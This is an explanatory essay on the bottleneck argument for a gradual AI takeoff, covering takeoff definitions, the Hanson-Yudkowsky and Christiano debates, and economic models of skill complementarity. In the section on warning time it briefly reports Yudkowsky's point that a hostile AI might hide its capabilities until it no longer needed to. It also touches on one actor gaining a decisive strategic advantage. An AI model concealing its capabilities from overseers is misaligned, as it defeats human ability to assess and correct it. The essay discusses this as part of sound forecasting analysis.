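# Bottleneck arguments against a sudden AI takeoff

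## What a sudden AI takeoff would be, and why skills matter to it

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having limited effects on the world to being far more capable than people at most work. Some forecasters expect a sudden takeoff, in which AI systems stay modestly useful for years until one of them becomes overwhelmingly powerful within days or weeks. Others expect a gradual takeoff, in which each generation of systems does somewhat more than the last, and the world has already changed a great deal by the time the most powerful systems exist. The bottleneck argument is one reason to expect a gradual takeoff. Its starting point is that getting things done in the world takes many different skills, and AI systems do not acquire all of them at the same time.

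Writers use the word "takeoff" loosely. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might arrive, described it in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) as something like the passage from a small source of influence to an overwhelming one, and added that the criteria for whether one has happened are generally ambiguous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sorted takeoffs by duration alone. On his scale, a fast one lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

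AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines "discontinuity" more narrowly, as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the line that past progress would predict. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, if the best chess program had gained 50 rating points a year for two decades, a new program 300 points above the old champion would represent six years of progress in one step. Computer chess did make a jump of about this size in 2007, worth a bit over five years of progress.

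The size of a jump depends on how someone extends the old trend and what they choose to plot. Miles per dollar on one brand of scooter will jump more than miles per dollar of transport in general. AI Impacts also excludes the first appearance of a thing. The number of scooters of a new model goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which would count as infinitely many years of progress but is uninformative. Likewise, the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would not count as a discontinuity just for being the first. It would count if some broad measure that people already cared about, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, jumped too. Jumps of more than about ten years in measures like that seem to be rare.

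### Trend, speed and date

People who argue about takeoff often conflate three questions: whether progress breaks its trend, how fast it is, and how soon AGI arrives. The answers can vary independently. One forecaster might expect AGI to arrive in 2060, without warning and over a weekend, while another might expect it in 2028, after progress that accelerates without breaking its trend.

The most damaging confusion is to treat a smooth rise as a slow one. Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff from the growth of computing power, argued in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* that a takeoff with no discontinuities could still last less than a year because the slope is steep. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The post reports that Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from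 being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems following within another year.

Davidson also separates what AI systems can do from what they change. A system that could readily automate a fifth of economic tasks counts towards his measure of capability even if no firm has yet installed it. Its effects depend much more on whether people decide to deploy it and on other obstacles to its use. A forecaster can therefore expect capability to rise steeply while its effects grow more gradually. Some of those who expect a jump instead predict years of capability with little visible result, after which the effects arrive all at once.

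### Christiano's doubling test

In February 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a testable definition of "slow takeoff". A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

The word "complete" matters because it means the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. If the two intervals could overlap, every takeoff would pass the test, because output that doubles within a single year has also at least doubled within any four-year window around that year, so long as the economy did not shrink in the rest of the window. To pass, a takeoff must therefore include a period when growth is already extraordinary but not yet explosive.

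A "slow" takeoff, as the test defines it, would still be much faster than today's growth. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That is growth of about 2.8 per cent a year. A four-year doubling needs about 19 per cent a year, nearly seven times as much, and a one-year doubling needs 100 per cent. A takeoff that passes Christiano's test could fit two successive doublings into five years, instead of the 50 they would take at today's pace. He calls this "slow" in contrast to the view that growth will go from a few per cent to something astronomical with no stage in between. He is not certain that view is wrong, and according to the same post he puts the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

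The test is still the most widely used definition in the debate, though critics doubt that economic output is the right measure. Under this definition, a gradualist has to show that AI well short of the most powerful kind will already be useful enough to transform the economy.

### Uneven skills

Current AI systems are very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder, an unevenness researchers call jaggedness. In research work in 2026, for example, AI systems speed up programming and mathematics considerably, while people still do other parts of the same job. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while humans must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

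Some of the unevenness comes from where companies put their effort. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that coding agents were basically the only competent agents of that year because the industry is small, cannot have many priorities, and had made automating engineering its main one. If that is right, the gaps in the skill profile partly result from companies' choices, and companies could choose to fill them.

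The bottleneck argument builds on this unevenness. Large undertakings, such as running a manufacturer or fighting a war, need many skills together, including planning, engineering, persuasion, judging whom to trust, and repairing machines on a factory floor. A surplus of one skill does little to make up for a lack of another. AI systems acquire these skills at different times, so when a breakthrough makes a system suddenly brilliant at one of them, the system can accomplish only somewhat more before its weakest skill limits it. Developers have to improve that skill, and then the next. Overall capability therefore rises in many modest steps, even though individual skills improve suddenly. The argument is about the size of these steps and leaves open how quickly they follow one another.

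Uneven skills can also be a reason to expect a sudden takeoff. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to reach a minimum standard on every relevant ability before anyone lets it drive alone. By then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would jump when such cars became common. The same could happen with AGI if the first system to match people on every skill is far ahead of them on most. AI Impacts answers that people usually adopt machines piecemeal. Drivers already navigate by computer, so self-driving cars will bring no sudden gain in navigation. But AI Impacts concedes that this answer does not cover every skill, since a human driver cannot gain a computer's speed while still doing the steering.

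### How the debate developed

The argument about sudden takeoff became public in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, record a live rematch in June 2011 and a further post by Hanson in 2014. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, where gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with no single moment when industry arrived. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to take between a few hours and a few years. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson interprets Yudkowsky as claiming that a cheap, unnoticed "small project machine in a basement" could become able to take over the world in about a weekend.

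Yudkowsky based his argument on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares this to reinvesting the interest from a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains a constant amount each year, so wealth follows *y* = *mt*. An investor who buys more bonds with it gains in proportion to his wealth, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which therefore grows exponentially, as *e*^(*mt*). An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking creates a longer feedback loop of the same kind. Yudkowsky thought such a loop would either peter out, as improvements failed to yield further improvements, or "go FOOM" (his term for a runaway rise). Progress at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a narrow case he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

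One reader commented under the essay that *m* can take any value, so the equation contains no keyhole and no line between fast and slow. That is a fair objection to the equation, but Yudkowsky, replying to a different commenter, argued that human timescales are a small target in a large range of possible speeds. He also listed bottlenecks, along with jumps and insights, among the things that make the path impossible to calculate, and he expected recursion to amplify such unevenness.

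Hanson's reply is the closest precursor to the bottleneck argument. He argues that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that a system that performs well across a wide range of them probably needs thousands of good software modules. To innovate much better than everyone else, a small project would have to improve a great many of those modules at once, while the rest of the world was improving them too.

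The debate restarted on 24 February 2018, when Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, announced AI Impacts' collection of reasons to expect a discontinuity near AGI. She did not yet find any of them compelling and asked readers to send better ones. Christiano published his own account the same day, and Grace says he had basically the same idea at the same time. His central claim was that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect.

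Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this directly in 2021, and much of the exchange concerned chimpanzees. Humans share most of their brain design with chimps and yet build nuclear plants, which suggested to Yudkowsky that a small change in design can produce many abilities at once. Brains that evolution had selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough for physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimps for technology or science, so easy improvements in those abilities went unmade for a long time, whereas AI companies do care about usefulness and will make such improvements as soon as they can. The disagreement relevant to the bottleneck argument is whether skills arrive together or one by one, and neither side had much direct evidence from AI systems at the time.

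Yudkowsky also argued that progress can be smooth on a measure that nobody was watching. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year and which researchers can test only roughly. A minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark in the year the AI goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Someone later finds the right measure, plots it, and sees the same rate of progress throughout.

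Economists came to the question through the study of automation. They call a task a "weak link" if its low output holds down the total. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft whose numbers they still call preliminary, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that in individual tasks the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour. The gains from automation come mainly from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. The tasks that remain with people then hold growth back. Jones concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, so the large gains will be delayed. He also warns that weak links may bring the dangers forward, a point gradualists tend to leave out. Disrupting one essential task can be enough to disrupt the whole system,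 so someone with an AI that is superhuman only at software could do great harm by hacking the financial system.

### Warning time and one actor pulling ahead

A gradual takeoff would give people warning and time to test systems slightly below human level, learn how those systems misbehave, and involve governments before the stakes became extreme. In a sudden takeoff, existing control methods would have to work the first time, without having been refined by trial and error. The dispute therefore matters to people deciding what to work on now. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff has reason to concentrate on getting the technical details right in advance, while someone who expects a gradual one has more reason to build the ability to steer governments and companies as the technology arrives.

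Even if capability rises smoothly, the warning may not come. Yudkowsky pointed out that regulation can keep useful but imperfect systems off the market, and that an AI with hostile aims might hide how capable it had become until it no longer needed to. In either case, outside observers would see little progress and then a sudden jump in capability.

The other stake is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to prevail over all others. AI Impacts thinks this arguably requires some large discontinuity, since otherwise rivals would have systems nearly as good. Grace takes a slightly weaker view, that somebody could take over the world without a step change in anything but that this seems less likely. The model in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* helps explain why. In it, projects discover ideas and either share or hoard them, and each progresses in proportion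 to the ideas it can use. If everyone starts innovating ten times faster, a stock of secret ideas that used to give a year's lead gives about five weeks, and a project that wants to stay a year ahead must hoard ten times as many. But five weeks at that pace bring as much progress as a year did before, so a rival only weeks behind may still have far less capable systems.

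## The bottleneck argument, premise by premise

The bottleneck argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The outcomes that matter in a takeoff, such as transforming an economy or overpowering rivals, need many different skills.
2. Those skills are complements, meaning that each raises the value of the others and plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another.
3. AI systems gain different skills at different times.
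4. No single advance supplies all the skills that are still missing.

Therefore, overall capability rises more smoothly than any one skill.

"Overall capability" means the ability to bring about the outcomes in the first premise. "More smoothly" means that its largest step, measured in years of earlier progress, is smaller than the largest steps in individual skills. One skill can jump by twenty years' worth of progress without refuting the argument, as long as overall capability advances by much less.

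### What each premise asserts

The first premise may hold for some goals and fail for others. In the discussion below his post *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested checking it by listing the skills, and combinations of skills, that would take the world past a point of no return if one faction had enough of them, and then finding a measure for each. One of his readers distinguished a broad advantage, spread across many capabilities, from a "tall" one in a single important capability. If a tall advantage is enough to reach some goal, the first premise is false for that goal and the argument doesn't apply to it.

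The journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang argue for the second premise in detail in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023). They claim that AI's hardest problems limit its effect on the economy. The idea comes from the economist William Baumol, who noted in the 1960s that when productivity rises unevenly, the weakest sector can hold back growth. In their example, an economy produces only essays and buildings, and AI makes writing a hundred times faster while construction stays the same. Because essays are a poor substitute for buildings, the economy might only double in size.

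A simple case reproduces that figure. Suppose half of all workers write and half build, people want the two products in fixed proportion, and workers can change trades. Once writing takes a hundredth of the labour it used to, almost everyone moves to building, and the economy produces nearly twice as much of both. If the writers cannot learn to build, the economy gains only extra writing, which people don't want without more building. Ramani and Wang note that the true figure depends on how demand responds to prices and incomes. They apply the same reasoning to research. A laboratory that needs people to summarise papers and to pipette fluids into test tubes will still have to wait for the pipetting after AI takes over the summaries.

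The third premise is that different capabilities improve in bursts that come at different times. Kokotajlo's reader argued that the easy discoveries in any capability come first and that later ones are harder. Each capability improves quickly when somebody starts to make headway on it and then levels off, and developers do not make headway on every capability at once. Ramani and Wang described an example in 2023, when language models were improving much faster than robots' fine motor control. However, a common cause behind several skills could make their bursts coincide.

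The fourth premise could fail even after decades of skills arriving one by one, if a last discovery then supplied all the rest. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model the debate about AI risk, examines this possibility by counting the breakthroughs still needed for human-level AI, which it assumes are all roughly the same size. If two remain, the last will take AI from far below human level to human level, while if fifty remain, each will be a small increment. For comparison, the modellers count three major paradigms in AI so far and perhaps thirty decent-sized breakthroughs. They would call fewer than ten further breakthroughs "few", though they had not settled what counts as one. They also allow for a "missing gear", a component without which the others do almost nothing. For example, a project to copy a human brain in software might be 99 per cent complete but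 have far less than 99 per cent of a brain's abilities.

Some people reject the fourth premise because they suspect that intelligence is simple, in which case one discovery could bring many skills at once. AI Impacts lists their reasons, including that evolution found intelligence fairly quickly and that the mental moves needed to play Go may be most of what's needed for a large class of intellectual work. AI Impacts finds this argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are still rare.

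In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Robin Hanson considered how unevenly citations are spread across different advances. He expected the spread in machine learning to be not much more uneven than it has been in most research fields. Even if he is right, citations are only an indirect guide to an advance's importance, and a field with an ordinary spread of citations could still make one discovery that matters more than all the others.

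### Averaging and the shifting constraint

Two different mechanisms could produce the smooth rise, and people who cite bottlenecks do not always say which one they mean.

The first is averaging. When his reader described capabilities advancing in bursts, Kokotajlo replied that taking over the world may require many capabilities, in which case the bursts might average out "thanks to law of large numbers". The law implies that the average of many independent quantities tends to be closer to its expected value than a single one is. If the bursts are independent and similar in size, the unevenness of the average falls with the square root of the number of capabilities, so it is a fifth as great with 100 capabilities as with four. Kokotajlo offered the averaging as a conjecture, adding "Or not" and calling it an important thing to model.

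He also suggested that the jumps might average out across factions, leaving all of them with about the same ability to take over. That is less plausible, because there may be only a few factions. *Historical Contingencies in the Evolution of States and Their Militaries*, a study in international relations, argues that chance plays a larger part in war than in other areas of policy because there are too few players for the law of large numbers to hold, and because militaries are so tightly integrated that a small shock can spread through a whole organisation.

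The second mechanism is a shifting constraint. The weakest skill determines the overall level of ability until an advance lifts it above the next weakest, which then becomes the constraint.

A company that designs, tests, makes and sells kitchen appliances can illustrate both. Suppose first that each of its four departments sells its work separately, with designs going to other manufacturers and testing time sold by the hour, and that each earns £1 million a year. The company then buys an AI that designs products ten times faster. If prices hold, income from design rises to £10 million and total income more than triples, from £4 million to £13 million. Averaging over only four departments does little to soften a tenfold gain in one of them. If the company had a hundred such departments, the same gain would raise its total income by 9 per cent.

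Now suppose the company earns money only from finished products in shops. Each year it can design 12 new products, test 15, make 20 and sell 30, so it launches 12. The AI raises the number of designs to 120, but launches rise only to 15, because the company can test only 15 products a year. A tenfold gain in testing then takes launches to 20, and a tenfold gain in manufacturing takes them to 30. Each tenfold gain raises launches by 25 to 50 per cent. The size of each increase depends on the gap between the weakest department and the next weakest, however large the advance.

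This pattern breaks down at the fourth department. A tenfold gain in selling would take launches from 30 to 120 at once, because every other department now has capacity to spare. A shifting constraint therefore keeps progress smooth only while the next weakest skill is close to the weakest. The example also assumes that the company cannot loosen the constraint sooner by moving idle designers into testing or hiring outside testers.

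The two mechanisms rely on the premises in different ways:

| Premise | Averaging | Shifting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Many skills | Needs a large number, with none dominant | Can work with a handful |
| 2. Complements | Does not need it | Depends on it |
| 3. Different times | Needs most jumps to be independent | Needs the weakest skills to improve separately |
| 4. No single advance supplies the rest | Fails if one advance supplies most of the skills | Holds while one essential skill is still missing |

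Averaging would not smooth out a breakthrough that greatly improved ninety skills out of a hundred, since nearly all the skills would jump together. But the constraint would remain if even one of the other ten skills were essential and irreplaceable. A readily available substitute for the weakest skill would remove the constraint without affecting the averaging. Evidence against one mechanism may therefore not count against the other.

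The shifting constraint is the stronger of the two when the jumps are large, as the company's figures show, and it is what most people mean by a bottleneck. But it depends heavily on the second premise, because the weakest skill limits overall performance less if other skills can partly substitute for it.

### Three arguments that resemble it

Ramani and Wang's essay combines the bottleneck argument with two others that support similar forecasts. One is that AI progress faces serious technical obstacles. They pointed to a possible shortage of language data by 2026, the rising cost of hardware and the eventual end of Moore's law (the long-running fall in the cost of computation). They also saw OpenAI's plan not to train GPT-5 for some time as a sign of a slowdown. OpenAI released that model in August 2025 and has since replaced it, so this evidence now looks weaker.

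That failure barely weakens the bottleneck argument, which is about how skills combine. The weakest skill would still limit the whole system if every skill improved ten times slower or ten times faster than it does now. General slowness does not rule out a jump either, since a field can make little progress for thirty years and then find the missing piece.

The essay's other argument is that laws and institutions delay adoption. Ramani and Wang give the example of London Underground drivers, who earn nearly twice the national median although technology that could wholly or partly replace them has existed for decades. The United States bans commercial supersonic flight over its territory. These obstacles limit the use of machines that already work, whereas the bottleneck argument is about machines that cannot yet do everything a task requires.

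A comment on *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, which discusses a post by the economist Eli Dourado, makes a similar point. The commenter writes that Dourado's case concerns only AI's effect on the economy, so someone persuaded by it should expect a gradual takeoff with smaller economic consequences and has no new reason to expect a sudden one.

The two kinds of delay can also end differently. A government can repeal a ban in a day, and firms could then start using abilities that AI systems have had for years. If the systems lack a skill, somebody still has to develop it.

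The third argument is that a slightly worse AI will come before a better one. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects this because the worse version of anything is easier to build. AI Impacts illustrates the consequence with audio players. A new player can spread to millions of computers at almost no cost, but on each one it only replaces a slightly worse player.

If Christiano's reasoning is right, even a single skill such as programming should improve in small steps. Under the bottleneck argument, programming ability could jump overnight, but the jump would do less for overall capability. A sudden gain in one skill would therefore be evidence against Christiano's claim but not against the bottleneck argument. Conversely, if a single skill were enough to reach some goal, bottlenecks would not prevent a sudden jump, but progress might still be gradual because a slightly worse system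 had come first.

### Ceiling, pace and safety

The four premises don't set a low limit on what AI can do. Once all four departments have improved, the appliance company launches ten times as many products as before. Ramani and Wang, who are sceptical of rapid change, say that neither their essay nor the research on economic growth rules out an explosion in growth. They doubt whether AI will clear every obstacle. Some reply that AI could automate AI research and then solve the remaining problems. Ramani and Wang answer that building such a system may require solving those same problems first.

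The pace is also uncertain. If a developer needs a month to improve each weak skill, ten such constraints in a row would last less than a year. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats a jump and an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, as separate questions. On its reading, Yudkowsky expects both, Christiano expects an explosion without a jump, and Hanson expects neither but still predicts an economy that doubles every few weeks or months.

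A smooth rise does not guarantee safety either. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff seems more likely to go well overall but is not unambiguously safer. Gradual progress can also take people across a threshold. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve steadily until one can reach the next island.

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress was continuous. He imagined something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster, in which a lead of four months to three years would probably be enough. He later withdrew the argument because such leads shrink as everyone's progress speeds up. But he still thought that a single corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research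 at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain such an advantage. He wrote that it might take over a government through lobbying and activism aided by its technology, so it would not have to defeat one in war.

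## How far one weak skill holds back the whole

Skills are weak complements if they merely work better together, and strong complements if each is useless without the others. Economists use a single number to measure how strongly skills complement each other, and the second premise of the bottleneck argument depends on its value.

In the strictest case, the weakest skill alone determines output. Suppose a project needs five skills, and each skill's level is the amount of work the project could finish per week if the other four were unlimited. An AI system with levels of 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 40 finishes one unit of work a week. Raising the first skill from 1 to 100 increases output only to 1.2, because the second skill then sets the limit. Raising the strongest skill from 40 to 4,000 would not change output.

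*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses left and right shoes to illustrate the case where the scarcest input strictly limits output. Someone with forty left shoes and one right shoe has one wearable pair. Few skills depend on each other this rigidly. A company with poor salespeople still sells somewhat more when its products improve, because good products need less selling. Treating the weakest skill as a strict limit therefore usually overstates how much it holds back the whole, sometimes by a great deal.

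### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. In Trammell and Korinek's definition, if one input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, and a buyer with a fixed budget responds by buying 2 per cent more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2. For left and right shoes it is zero, because people buy them in pairs whatever the prices.

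Skills inside an AI system have no prices, but the same number can describe how they combine. For *n* equally weighted skills, the standard formula is:

*Y* = [(*s*₁^*ρ* + *s*₂^*ρ* + … + *s*ₙ^*ρ*) / *n*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*Y* is the output of the whole, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the levels of the skills, and *σ* is the elasticity. The exponent *ρ* is a convenient way of writing *σ*. Dividing by *n* means a system with every skill at 1 has an output of 1. As *σ* falls towards zero, output approaches the strict minimum. As *σ* grows without limit, *ρ* approaches 1 and output approaches the ordinary average. At *σ* = 1 the exponent is zero and the formula is undefined, but its limit there is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of all the levels multiplied together.

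Suppose a system has ten skills, all at level 1, and one of them is halved. If the skills are perfect substitutes, raising one other skill to 1.5 restores the lost output. At an elasticity of 1, that other skill has to reach 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, no level is high enough, and the system can recover only by improving several skills or repairing the damaged one.

Now take the same ten skills at 1 and raise one of them to 1,000:

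| Elasticity | Output after the gain | Highest output that further gains in that skill could bring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict minimum) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 2.0 | No limit |
| 2 | 16.5 | No limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 100.9 | No limit |

The same thousandfold advance can leave overall capability unchanged, double it or multiply it by a hundred, depending on how easily skills substitute for one another. Saying that skills are complements is therefore not a reason to expect a smooth takeoff unless one also says how strongly. The argument is very strong if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, because the advance then adds 11 per cent to overall capability. It is weak if the elasticity is 2, because overall capability then rises sixteenfold, a large jump on almost any measure.

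Overall output has a ceiling when the elasticity of substitution is below one and no ceiling when it is one or higher, but crossing that threshold changes little for gains of ordinary size. Even a thousandfold gain in one skill multiplies output by 1.64 at an elasticity of 0.9 and by 2.0 at an elasticity of 1. The ceiling matters mainly to people who expect one skill to improve almost without limit.

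The effect of improving a skill also depends on its starting level. At an elasticity of 0.5, the five skills from the earlier example give an output of 1.65. Improving the weakest from 1 to 100 raises output to 2.46, a gain of 49 per cent, compared with 20 per cent under the strict rule. A hundredfold improvement in the strongest skill adds less than 1 per cent. A breakthrough in something AI systems already do well would therefore raise their overall capability much less than one that fixed their worst weakness.

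The overall score of a real AI system is just as sensitive to the choice of elasticity. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies the formula to ten scores for GPT-5. They cover abilities such as mathematics, reasoning, memory and vision, and 100 per cent is the level of a well-educated adult. The ordinary average of the scores is 58 per cent, and their geometric mean is 16 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.5, the result rounds to zero.

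The low figures come largely from one ability. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number, so the 16 per cent depends partly on the number chosen.

Fourati favours the stricter averages, arguing that human abilities depend on one another. Fourati also compares GPT-5's overall score with its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. Averaging across the range of elasticities gives GPT-5 a score of 24 per cent, which is closer to those results than 58 per cent is. But the percentages measure different things, so their closeness is weak evidence about how abilities combine. To estimate the elasticity, researchers would need to measure how much more a system accomplishes when one ability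 improves and the others stay the same.

### Amdahl's law and freed time

Computer engineers have long used one case of the formula under another name. Amdahl's law predicts how much faster a program will run after they speed up part of it:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original running time that the improvement affects, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a program takes 100 minutes, and engineers make the part that takes 80 of those minutes ten times faster. That part now takes 8 minutes and the rest still takes 20, so the program finishes in 28 minutes, about 3.6 times faster. Even if the improved part took no time, the other 20 minutes would remain, so the program can never become more than 5 times faster.

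Amdahl's law averages speeds using the harmonic mean, which is the number of items divided by the sum of their reciprocals. If the program has ten parts that originally took equal time, and two still run at speed 1 while eight run at speed 10, the harmonic mean of their speeds is 10/(2 + 8/10), again about 3.6. The elasticity formula becomes the harmonic mean when *ρ* is −1, which makes the elasticity 0.5. In the example of ten skills, *p* is 0.1 and *s* is 1,000, so the law gives the same 1.11.

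The elasticity here is 0.5 and not zero, even though the program has to complete every part, because the processor starts on the slow parts as soon as it has finished the fast ones and so uses the time it saves. Under the strict rule, freed capacity stays idle, like the designers at the appliance company who could not help with testing. A process in which every step is necessary can therefore improve by more than its weakest step does, provided that time or labour can move between steps.

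Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculate how much such movement could raise the output of a whole economy. They suppose that AI makes the output of most tasks effectively unlimited, while a share *f* of tasks still needs scarce resources. If all those resources move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of *f*^((1−*ρ*)/*ρ*). When tasks are strict complements, this factor is 1/*f*. It equals 2 for the economy of essays and buildings, where half the work still needs scarce resources, and 5 for the computer program, where a fifth does.

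The gains are much larger if tasks can replace one another even a little. With a tenth of tasks still not automated and an elasticity of substitution of one third, output rises about 32 times. If resources could not move to the remaining tasks, the same automation would raise it only about three times. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI automated 90 per cent of tasks within ten years, growth could be explosive even while people still held jobs that limit production.

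They regard this as shakier than their other arguments for explosive growth. AI labour will be limited, and they estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most perhaps 100 million simulated workers. Automation could also take too long for growth to become explosive. But their calculation does show that even a severe bottleneck can allow a very large gain.

### O-rings and weak links

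Moving resources to a weak step helps if the step is slow. It may not help if the people or machines doing it are bad at it. The economist Michael Kremer built a model around that difference, named after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gives the expected output of a firm as:

*E*(*y*) = *k*^*α* × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *nB*

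The firm carries out *n* tasks, and *q* for each one is the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after a worker performs it. A *q* of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95 per cent of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or one who always leaves it with 95 per cent of its value. *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. The term *k*^*α* accounts for capital's contribution, which is unrelated to the bottleneck.

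The qualities of the steps multiply, so small flaws compound quickly. A product that goes through ten steps, each with a quality of 0.9, keeps 35 per cent of its value. Perfecting one step raises that to 39 per cent, while raising all ten to 0.99 brings it to 90 per cent. If nine steps are perfect and the tenth has a quality of 0.1, the product keeps 10 per cent of its value.

Kremer used this to explain why modest differences in skill between countries could produce enormous differences in income. The same idea explains why the best workers tend to work together. Good work at one step is worth more when the other steps go well, so firms with excellent staff will pay the most for another excellent worker.

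Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within one production process. A restaurant cannot make up for the lack of a good chef by hiring two mediocre ones. If the same is true of an AI system's weak skill, giving the system more time or running more copies of it will not remove the constraint.

In one respect, the O-ring model is less strict than people often suppose. Raising any single quality by 10 per cent raises output by 10 per cent, whichever step is weakest. With ten skills at an elasticity of one, it also makes no difference which skill improves, but the same 10 per cent gain raises output by only about 1 per cent. The O-ring model limits gains tightly because no quality can exceed 1, so improving a step with a quality of 0.9 can raise output by at most about 11 per cent. This limit fits reliability well, since a seal can do no better than hold. It fits invention less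 well, because a superhuman designer might come up with a product worth a thousand times more than the firm's current one. The model therefore supports the bottleneck argument better where AI prevents mistakes than where it makes something far more valuable.

Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, offers a more flexible model in which the elasticity can vary. He too wanted to explain differences in income between countries, which exceed 50-fold at the extremes. In his example, instructions for making socks are of little use to a firm that cannot import knitting machines, has an erratic electricity supply or does not know its market. Jones thinks the elasticity between inputs such as electricity, transport and raw materials is probably below one, which gives the scarcest input the most influence over output.

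He also found that complementarity often has smaller effects than one might expect, because producers can substitute one input for another. The sock factory needs electricity, for example, but it may be able to buy a generator. Producers in rich countries have so many ways to substitute that a single failure seldom ruins a project. This is a reason not to read too much into a list of a project's essential inputs.

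Another part of the same model works in the other direction, because many products are also inputs to other products. Expensive electricity raises costs for banks and builders, which makes it harder to finance and build new dams, which keeps electricity expensive. In a simple version, doubling productivity throughout the economy multiplies output by 8, compared with 2.8 if firms used no inputs from one another. If AI skills support one another in a similar way, a single weakness could do more harm than the ten-skill formula suggests, and repairing it could bring a larger gain. Poor memory, for instance, could slow the learning of every other skill.

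### Redesigning the process

The main objection to all these calculations is that elasticity can change over time, as people redesign a process around whatever has become plentiful. The appliance company in the earlier example can design 120 products a year but test only 15. It could instruct its AI to base many of its designs on a motor and casing that have already passed their tests, so that each of those products needs only a little further testing. Extra design work would then replace some of the testing, even though the company had not become any better at testing.

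Economists reply that short-run and long-run elasticities differ. When petrol becomes more expensive, a commuter can do little in the first month except drive less. Over ten years, she can buy an electric car or move closer to work. The long-run elasticity is higher because she can change more, but that alone does not make it greater than one.

Jones and Tonetti's model includes both substitution and bottlenecks. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3. Farmers, for example, have gone from tilling the soil by hand to using an ox and plough, and now a satellite-guided tractor, but they have always had to till it. The elasticity between capital and labour in the model is higher than 0.3 because firms can transfer tasks from people to machines. If they could not transfer any, it would also be 0.3.

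Most estimates of that higher figure are below one, which suggests that the elasticity between tasks is even lower. This is a good reply to the claim that redesign always removes bottlenecks. But the estimates concern machines and workers in past economies, so they are only indirect evidence of how an AI system's skills combine.

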